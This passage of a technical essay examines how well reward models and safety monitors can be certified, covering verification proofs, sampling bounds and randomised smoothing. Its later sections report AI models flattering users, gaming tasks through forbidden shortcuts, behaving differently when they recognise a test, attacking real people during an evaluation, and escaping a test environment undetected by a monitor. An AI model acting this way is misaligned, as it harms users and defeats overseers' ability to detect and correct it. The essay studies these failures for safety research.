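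Those figures are for the peak, which Aouad and colleagues found by checking the gold reward at each $n$. A developer without a gold reward has to guess where the peak is. The gold reward in these experiments is also a neural network, and a proxy may match another network more easily than it matches people's judgements.

### Rewording and unfamiliar responses

Optimisation can exploit any feature that a reward model wrongly rewards, so it is useful to know how easily harmless changes to a text move the score. Evaluators can look for errors without new labels by rewording responses. If the rewording preserves the meaning of two responses, their correct ranking stays the same, so a reward model that reverses its ranking must be wrong either before or after the change.

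In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to a standard benchmark of response pairs and tested ten leading reward models. The changes ranged from natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to ones closer to attacks, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Several other changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that ranked first on the original benchmark no longer did so under 18 of the 28 changes. Some of the automatic changes may have altered the meaning slightly, but that could hardly explain such large drops.

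The same researchers then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this cut the drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and it also helped with changes unlike paraphrasing. Part of the smaller drop came from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. After the changes, the new model was still more accurate than the standard one, at 57.7% against 54.1%. On safety questions it was less accurate both before and after the changes. The researchers also used each reward model to align a language model, and a language model acting as judge preferred the responses from the one aligned with the robust reward model in up to 59% of cases.

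Another approach keeps the reward model unchanged but lowers its scores on unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses. The network tends to predict poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score before choosing the best of $n$ responses.

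They tested this "caution" on responses from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with $n$ up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
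| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On the two benchmarks not used for training, however, caution alone worked better than caution combined with the reward model. The benefit there came from choosing typical responses.

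Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-$n$ in a simplified setting with a linear reward, but their proof does not cover real reward models. One of their examples suggests that the penalty detects unfamiliar responses. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th, probably because the solution ignored the required answer format. A wrong solution in the usual format might have looked familiar enough to keep its place.

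## Proofs computed from a network's weights

The lower bounds on sample counts apply to anyone who can learn about a function only by evaluating it. The owner of a reward model or monitor can also read its weights, which determine its output at every input. A computer can use the weights to prove statements about infinitely many inputs. In 1992, mathematicians argued over whether limits on partial information matter to someone who has complete information, and their dispute carries over closely to this case.

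### The 1992 dispute over partial information

Beresford Parlett, in *Some basic information on information-based complexity theory*, criticised the theory's treatment of matrices. A standard task is to solve $Ax=b$, where $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and $b$ is a vector of $n$ numbers. When $n$ is large, many methods only multiply the matrix by vectors and build an answer from $b$, $Ab$, $A^2b$ and so on. Traub and Woźniakowski had studied the best answer that any method could guarantee from the first few of these products. Parlett objected that the problem itself doesn't impose this restriction, because a numerical analyst has the matrix itself and can test any proposed answer $v$ by computing $b-Av$. On this view, the theorems describe one family of methods and don't establish how hard the task is in general.

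Parlett also complained that the theory counts each multiplication but not the work of learning that the matrix belongs to a certain class. In one published comparison, a method needed one fewer multiplication because it used a number given in the definition of the class. Finding that number for a real matrix might be harder than solving the equation approximately.

Traub and Woźniakowski, in *Perspectives on information-based complexity* (1992), replied that the theory lets the solver multiply the matrix by any vectors, chosen using earlier results. Other mathematicians had proved that, for many important classes of matrices, the sequence $b, Ab, A^2b,\dots$ needs at most about twice as many multiplications as the best choice. The theory therefore derived the use of this sequence rather than assuming it. Allowing only multiplications reflects practice, because most entries of a large matrix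 are usually zero, so multiplying it by a vector takes little computation. Some restriction is also necessary, since a single number could in principle encode every entry of the matrix. But they agreed that matrices are an unusual case for their theory, because $n$ multiplications reveal the whole matrix.

Their formulas show how much knowledge of the class can be worth. Suppose the matrix is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, and the largest is at most $M$ times the smallest. For large $M$ and small $\varepsilon$, an answer with $\|b-Ax\|\le\varepsilon\|b\|$ takes about

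$$\frac{\sqrt M}{2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

multiplications. With $M=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ this is about 380, even for a matrix with a million rows. If some eigenvalues may be negative, and the same limit applies to their absolute values, the count rises to about 76,000.

Traub and Woźniakowski saw no reason to count the work of obtaining such knowledge as part of the computation. Textbook error bounds for numerical integration assume a limit on the second derivative, and nobody counts the work of establishing that limit. They treated checking the assumption as a separate problem, often an impossible one, because no finite number of values can show that a continuous function is differentiable.

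Each side is right about a different one of the two functions, the component $g$ and its reference judgement $f$. The component resembles Parlett's matrix because its owner has it in full, so counting point samples reveals little about how hard it is to bound. The reference judgement resembles the unknown function in an integration problem, since nobody has a complete description of it. Parlett's complaint about free knowledge also applies to $f$, because labels alone may not be enough to establish that $f$ belongs to the assumed class.

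### Bounding a network over a range of inputs

Take a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units,

$$g(x) = \varrho(x) - 2\,\varrho\big(x-\tfrac12\big),$$

for inputs between −1 and 1. Its graph is zero up to $x=0$, rises to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to zero at $x=1$. Suppose the owner wants a computer to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

Interval bound propagation replaces the single input with the whole range and calculates a range for each later quantity in turn.

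| Quantity | Smallest possible value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1 | 1 |
| $\varrho(x)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x-\tfrac12$ | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| $\varrho(x-\tfrac12)$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $g(x)$ | −1 | 1 |

The upper limit in the last row combines the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second, $1-2\times0$. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it proves that the output is at most 1 for the infinitely many inputs in the range. But this bound is too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. The first unit reaches 1 only at $x=1$, where the second unit is 0.5, and the intervals don't include the fact that both units depend on the same $x$.

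Linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, $\varrho(x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$. The second unit, $\varrho(x-\tfrac12)$, never falls below $\tfrac14(x-\tfrac12)$. Substituting both lines gives

$$g(x)\ \le\ \frac{x+1}{2}-\frac12\Big(x-\frac12\Big) = \frac34 .$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, so the bound holds over the whole range. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for the second unit, and 1/4 gives the tightest bound. In large networks, verifiers tune these slopes by gradient ascent.

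The verifier closes the remaining gap by branching, which here means splitting the range at $x=0.5$, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 0.5. Above it, both units are on, so $g(x)=x-2(x-\tfrac12)=1-x$, which is at most 0.5. This gives the owner a proof that the output never exceeds 0.5.

The weights also limit the slope of $g$. Each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so the slope of $g$ lies between −2 and 1. An evaluator could therefore use $a=2$ as the component's share of $K$ in the bound "largest observed error plus $Kr$". Branching would find the true value of $a$, which is 1.

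### The cost of exact answers

One split was enough for two hidden units. If $k$ units may each be on or off, they can have up to $2^k$ combinations. A network of 300 units, small by current standards, could have about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds let a verifier discard most combinations, many at a time, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Agarwal uses this result in the hardness argument against certifying alignment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a set of test problems that show why verification is hard. Each problem turns a logic puzzle into a network whose inputs stand for true (1) or false (0). A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C". This clause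 fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, which a single unit can detect by computing $\varrho(C-A-B)$. Other units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input activates none of these units, so a fast exact verifier could solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

This is a limit on computation. The weights determine the answer, so a long enough search will find it, whereas no amount of computing recovers a function's values between samples. The limit also concerns the hardest cases. At least two tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

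### Networks that verifiers can handle

The competition gives each tool a network, a range of inputs and a property that the output should have. The tool must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branching on graphics processors, won both years. In 2026 it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, together 94% of the regular problems. The table gives its results on five sets.

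| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

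Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has far more parameters than either image classifier, but only five of its inputs vary, so a verifier can split their ranges into small boxes. The organisers also removed the easiest problems from the classifier set, so the 40 failures out of 200 in that set overstate the difficulty of a typical image.

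Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best-certified model for changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value classified 84% of test images correctly. A verifier could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change for only 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such models, the verifier had not resolved 2,994 of 60,000 checks after 1,000 seconds each.

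A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for another tool. These counts include missing counterexamples. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

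One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and reports a property as true when its samples and searches find no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave 204 such verdicts on the regular problems, and the organisers penalised two of its answers on the image generators. Sampling is useful for finding counterexamples, but it was unreliable as a method of proof even with only five varying inputs.

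Artificial intelligence has begun to reduce the work of building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

### Text filters and language models

The 2026 problems included no reward model. The closest things to a safety monitor were two small text filters. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which a filter with 128 hidden units then classifies.

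The benchmark's creators took sentences that the filter should recognise, generated rewordings of each, and drew the smallest box around the rewordings' embeddings. Each problem is to determine whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere inside the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. The filters therefore failed somewhere in 61% of the boxes, even though they had been trained to resist such failures.

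A refutation does not always reveal a dangerous sentence, because the point where the filter fails may not be the embedding of any text. A proof covers only the points in its box, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also takes the embedding model as given, although that model is much larger than the filter and does much of the processing. Extending the guarantee to the whole domain can require a huge number of boxes. For example, filling a 30-dimensional cube with side 1 would take $10^{30}$ boxes with side 0.1.

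*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to test whether the predicted next token stays the same under every small change to a prompt's embeddings. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 prompts. However, the bound includes a safety factor that comes from experiments. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the prompts, but some of the method's certificates turned out to be false, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. They then found no false certificates in 450 checks on 150 examples from GPT-2 and a smaller model. The researchers appear to have chosen the factor using those same examples. If so, the checks don't support even the usual statistical bound on the rate of false certificates. To make the method give a proof, researchers would have to derive the factor from the weights.

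Reward models and monitors built from current language models have billions of parameters. No verifier in these competitions handled a network close to that size with text as the varying input.

### Randomised smoothing

A method that needs only queries can also certify a neighbourhood, provided the developer is willing to change the component. Suppose a monitor reads a list of $d$ numbers. Randomised smoothing adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, runs the monitor on many noisy copies and returns the majority verdict. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an input can move before that verdict can change. If the monitor flags a noisy copy with probability $p>\tfrac12$, the majority verdict stays the same at every input within Euclidean distance

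$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Moving the input by a distance $s$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The probability of flagging falls most for a monitor that flags everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For that monitor, it falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma)$, which equals one half exactly when $s=r$.

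If $\sigma=0.5$ and the monitor flags all 1,000 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 1.37. Testing 100,000 copies without a disagreement would extend the radius only to 2.0.

This is consistent with the lower bounds for unknown functions, because the certificate covers the smoothed monitor, and the noise limits how fast that monitor's probability of flagging an input can change. The slope is at most $0.4/\sigma$, however erratic the original network is.

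The usefulness of the radius depends on $d$, even though the formula for the radius does not contain it. An attacker who changes every input by $t$ moves a Euclidean distance of $t\sqrt d$. For an image with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.37 allows a change of only 0.0035 in each, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. More noise would enlarge the radius but also obscure the image. Several research groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise do not remove this dependence on dimension when the attacker may change every input.

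### Writing down the correct judgement

All these methods prove statements about $g$, but a certificate of accuracy concerns $h=g-f$, so someone must also make a claim about $f$ over a whole region. Suppose a verifier proves that a reward model scores every answer in some region between 0.8 and 0.9, and experts assert that the correct score there is always between 0.7 and 1. The error is then at most 0.2 throughout the region. The experts' range is a specification, a written statement of what counts as correct, and the verifier does not prove it.

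Some fields already have such statements. In the power-grid problems, a network predicts how to run a grid, and the correct behaviour follows from physical rules, such as the balance between the power entering and leaving each junction. The problems include these rules as extra layers, so the combined network outputs the size of any violation. The verifier then has both parts of the error and needs no labels.

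In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems in general. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. An auditor could check the proof without trusting the system or testing it on every input.

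Andrew Dickson argued against such hopes in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, because a proof covers a mathematical model, and the threats that worry people most involve biological and social systems that nobody can model accurately enough. Reward models are difficult to verify even without modeling the world, because "a good answer to this medical question" has no agreed formula. Developers could train a second network to represent the specification and prove that the reward model agrees with it. But they would then need labels to check whether the second network agrees with people, so the sampling problem would return.

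Supporters can answer that a specification can be useful without capturing all of human judgement. For example, a developer could require a monitor to flag every transcript that contains a command to delete log files, since a short program can recognise such commands. A proof that the monitor does this would be valuable against an adversary who varies everything else in the transcript. But it would not cover misbehaviour that nobody thought to describe, and even experts can disagree about how to label some cases, such as gaming a task's specification.

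In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied a different kind of property, average accuracy. They proved lower bounds on it, computed from the weights, for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each further position multiplies the number of runs by 64. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, many of which used an understanding of how the model works to shorten the calculation. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, though a more faithful understanding of the model made the bounds tighter. One obstacle was that the weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. A short proof has to allow for the worst case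 for each irregularity, and these allowances for error add up through the network.

This method could in principle certify a mean error without drawing any samples, which neither the statistical tests nor the robustness proofs can do. It still needs the correct answer for every input and a stated distribution of inputs. When the task is to find the largest number in a list, one line of code gives the correct answer.

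## Observations of deployed systems and the fit of the assumptions

Every guarantee and impossibility theorem described so far assumes something about which inputs can occur and something about which functions the error function $h$ could be. Someone who objects that deployment does not fit the theory may be disputing either assumption.

The grid certificate covers inputs that are pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and it assumes that $h$ has a slope of at most 2. If a user submits the pair (1.2, 0.5), the input lies outside the domain, so the certificate does not cover it even if the slope limit is correct. If $h$ has a slope of 7 somewhere between two test points, $h$ is outside the model class, though every input may lie inside the domain. The evaluator can repair the first failure by extending the grid, but the second requires a new argument about how steep the errors can be.

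Unfamiliar inputs usually belong to the domain. A certificate for every string of text covers a transcript in Welsh, and it still holds if attackers start writing in Welsh more often. A bound on the frequency of failures, however, depends on how common such transcripts are. Conversely, $h$ can violate a slope limit even when deployed inputs look exactly like the test inputs.

### Larger and smaller model classes

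Suppose a theorem concerns a model class $F$, but an evaluator's knowledge about $h$ supports a different class $G$. A lower bound on the number of samples means that any method using fewer samples fails on some function in $F$. If $G$ contains $F$, that function is also in $G$, so the bound still holds. An upper bound means that some method using that many samples works for every function in $F$, so the same method works for every function in $G$ if $F$ contains $G$.

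| Relation between the classes | Lower bound proved for $F$ | Upper bound proved for $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ contains $F$ | Holds for $G$ | May fail |
| $G$ lies inside $F$ | May fail | Holds for $G$ |
| $G$ and $F$ partly overlap | Holds if $G$ contains the fooling functions | May fail |

Berner and colleagues prove their lower bound for any class that contains the ReLU networks, and their upper bound for a class made up only of these networks. If an evaluator allows that correct judgement might not be a network, the class becomes larger, but the lower bound still holds.

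The last row of the table matters most in practice, because a proof uses only a few members of $F$. For functions with a slope limit, the proof uses the distance to the nearest sample and the negative of that distance. To show that the bound doesn't apply, a critic must justify excluding those functions. Even then the bound may hold, because other functions in $G$ may be just as hard.

Shrinking the domain has a similar effect to shrinking the class. Removing inputs cannot raise the worst-case error, so an upper bound on the error over a whole cube also holds over the points that represent real texts. A lower bound for the cube may not hold over those points, because a fooling function could be large only at points that represent no text.

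### Text as a domain

Most of the theorems concern inputs that fill a cube, whereas text is discrete. The general definitions in Krieg and Ullrich allow the domain to be any set. The number of strings is finite, about $10^{470}$ in the earlier example of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so an evaluator could in principle label them all and would not need a model class.

The covering argument works on strings almost unchanged when there are fewer labels. Let the distance between two strings be the number of positions at which they differ, and suppose that changing one token changes the error by at most 0.01. The fooling function is 0.01 times the distance to the nearest labelled string. A guarantee of 0.25 therefore requires every string to differ from some labelled string in at most 25 positions. About $10^{141}$ strings are within that distance of any given string, so the evaluator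 needs at least $10^{329}$ labels.

The lower bound of $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ samples for infinitely smooth functions also holds when every variable must be 0 or 1. The fooling function in that proof is linear in each sum of two variables, so it reaches its largest absolute value at a point where every sum is 0 or 2, which means that the two variables in each pair are both 0 or both 1. An evaluator whose inputs are lists of 100 zeros and ones therefore needs at least $2^{50}$ labels.

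Real texts make up a tiny part of the possible strings, most of which are gibberish. Researchers describe this kind of concentration by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying in a set of points. In 2023, Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues estimated it for the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the tokens of a text, often 768 numbers per token. For fluent human writing, the average was about 9 in several languages with alphabets and about 7 in Chinese. Covering a nine-dimensional unit cube to within 0.1 takes about 2 million points, while covering a 768-dimensional one takes about $10^{537}$.

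However, the estimate of 9 describes how tokens vary within one text, whereas an evaluator would have to cover all the texts the system might receive. The estimate also describes ordinary writing, which an attacker need not produce. To use a low intrinsic dimension in a certificate, the developer would need a way to reject texts outside the low-dimensional set.

### Structure and sudden jumps

The reference judgement may have much more structure than a slope limit describes. Suppose a transcript counts as misbehaviour exactly when it contains a particular forbidden word, and the evaluator knows this rule but not the word. If each token is a word, 500 transcripts of 100 different words cover the vocabulary. One of them is labelled "misbehaviour", and the evaluator can find the forbidden word in it with at most seven more labels by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. So at most 507 labels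 determine the correct verdict on all $10^{470}$ transcripts.

The saving shrinks quickly as the rule involves more words. If misbehaviour requires two particular words to occur together, there are 1.25 billion possible pairs, and a transcript can contain at most 4,950 of them. The evaluator may see only "harmless" labels until almost all pairs have appeared, which takes at least 250,000 labels. For five words, it takes at least $3.5\times10^{13}$ labels.

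The forbidden-word rule's verdict also jumps when one word changes. Unless the monitor's verdict changes at the same place, the limit of 0.01 per token is false and a certificate based on it is invalid. So a reference judgement can be simple enough that a lower bound doesn't apply, yet too abrupt for a smoothness guarantee. The evaluator can still certify the monitor, but the certificate has to rely on an assumption about the rule's form instead of a slope limit.

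The labels cannot establish that form, because the true rule could make an exception for one particular sentence, and the 507 transcripts would almost certainly not contain that sentence.

### Noisy labels and disagreement

Many of the theorems assume exact values, but human labelers make mistakes. The lower bounds still hold, because an evaluator with exact labels could add random mistakes to them. So if a given number of exact labels is too few for a guarantee, the same number of noisy labels is also too few. But guarantees proved for exact labels may fail when the labels are noisy.

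Voting reduces mistakes that judges make independently. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of a panel of 11 is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Labelling 3,000 transcripts this way takes 33,000 judgements and still leaves about 35 wrong labels. A flawless monitor would disagree with the 35 wrong labels, so an evaluator who trusted them could certify only that its error rate is at most about 1.5%. With correct labels, the bound would be 0.1%.

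Voting makes labels less accurate when most judges share a mistake. If 80% of people find a confident wrong answer convincing, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label.

People also disagree without anyone being mistaken, which leaves the correct label unclear. Krieg and Ullrich observe that researchers often treat data as values of a function without knowing whether such a function exists. A developer can define one by convention, for instance by letting $f(x)$ be the share of a stated panel that approves of a response, so that a response that divides the panel evenly has a reference judgement of 0.5. The certificate would bound how far the component differs from that panel's average opinion, and a different panel could require a different certificate.

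### An update that passed its tests

A 2025 OpenAI release shows what can happen when the labels measure something other than the property that matters. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

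OpenAI trained the update using reinforcement learning that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' positive response.

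This behaviour was common enough for the company to recognise it after two days of ordinary use, unlike the errors in the theorems, which lie between samples. If 5% of responses had been clearly sycophantic, an evaluator who judged 59 random responses for sycophancy would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the evaluators were measuring other functions, such as correctness in mathematics and users' approval. A million more approval ratings would have made the estimate of approval more precise without measuring sycophancy.

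OpenAI's early assessment was also that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combination may have caused the problem. Testing each change separately would miss such an interaction, as would the 401 samples for a sum of one-variable functions. But OpenAI tested the combined model before release, so the lack of a test for sycophancy still seems the more important cause.

The GPT-4o case shows that good results on that set of tests do not guarantee acceptable behaviour. It gives almost no information about how often such tests fail, since people know about it only because something went wrong. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. Even if exactly one of them had failed, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 0.5% to 72%.

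### Models that recognise a test

A test result is informative about deployment only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. This is doubtful for language models, because they can often distinguish tests from deployment. In the theorems' terms, the model still computes a single function, but the signs of a test are part of its input, so test and deployment inputs may come from different regions of the domain.

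The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

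Suppose, pessimistically, that the model always behaves well when it considers the possibility that it is being tested, and that it never considers this in deployment. Then only the remaining 4% of test runs are informative, or about 40 of 1,000. If none of the 1,000 shows misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in runs like those 40 is 7.2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were informative. Srivastava's lower bound for passive testing depends on the chance of missing every informative run, which is about $2\times10^{-18}$ here, so the bound is practically zero. It would matter if the model failed to suspect a test in only one run in 10,000.

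These calculations take the 96% at face value. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make the informative share smaller. It might also suspect a test during real use, which would make the test runs more like deployment than the calculations assume.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. This distinction is central to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator cannot correct the test result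 without knowing the direction of the effect.

Two experiments suggest that behavior can differ in either direction between evaluations and real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate.

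*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in the opposite direction from that gap, in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The finding may be compatible with the OpenAI result, since the added line states what the benchmark measures as well as that the environment is part of one.

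A test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

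A new model also changes the inputs that a monitor receives. AISI asked models to leave an isolated test environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed successes made up about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of the risk in ordinary use, but they show that a low miss rate measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

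### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

The certificates discussed so far require the component to answer every input. If the component may refuse, a developer can sometimes guarantee the accuracy of the answers it gives, even when an adversary chooses the inputs.

The simplest rule uses a slope limit. Suppose the error function is zero at every labelled input and changes by at most the distance between inputs, measured in the maximum norm. If the component answers only within 0.1 of a labelled input, no answer is wrong by more than 0.1. But with ten variables, the region around one labelled input fills about a ten-millionth of the cube, so with 10,000 labels the component must refuse at least about 99.9% of the cube. The curse of dimensionality now produces refusals instead of errors. If the inputs in use cluster around the labelled ones, the component may still answer most of them.

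*Beyond Perturbations* (Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a less restrictive method for yes-or-no functions that requires no measure of distance between inputs. It assumes that the reference judgement $f$ belongs to a known model class and that the labelled inputs come from some fixed distribution. The new inputs can be arbitrary, but the method must receive them as a batch before it selects which to answer.

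The developer chooses a function $g$ from the class that agrees with all the labels. The algorithm then searches the class for another function that also agrees with all the labels but disagrees with $g$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. If it finds one, the component refuses the inputs on which the two functions disagree. The algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such function exists.

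When the search ends, the inputs that $g$ still answers and gets wrong make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch. If there were more, $f$ would be a rival, because it agrees with all the labels. In the proof, the possible fooling functions determine which inputs to refuse.

The method also refuses few ordinary inputs. Each rival removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rivals. Suppose the class contains $N$ functions and the developer has $n$ labels. With 95% confidence, every function in the class that agrees with all the labels differs from $f$ on at most a share $\ln(20N)/n$ of the original distribution. The refused region therefore has probability at most

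$$\Big(1+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)\frac{\ln(20N)}{n}$$

under that distribution. With $N=2^{1000}$, a million labels and $\varepsilon=0.03$, this is 2.4%.

For infinite classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use the VC dimension $D$, which measures how varied a class of yes-or-no functions is. With $n$ labels and $n$ new inputs, their method keeps both the error rate on the new inputs and the refusal rate for ordinary inputs to the order of $\sqrt{D/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of input variables only through $D$, and it holds against an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the method.

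But the guarantee doesn't limit how many of the adversary's inputs the component refuses. It may refuse every input if the whole batch is unfamiliar. Finding rivals can also take an infeasible amount of computation for complicated classes.

A 3% error rate may be too high as well, because it allows 30 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000. To rule out all wrong answers, the component would have to refuse every input on which some function in the class fits the labels but disagrees with $g$. If the class contains the ReLU bumps of Berner and colleagues, that includes every input with enough unlabeled space around it to fit a bump.

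### Checking a batch before using the component

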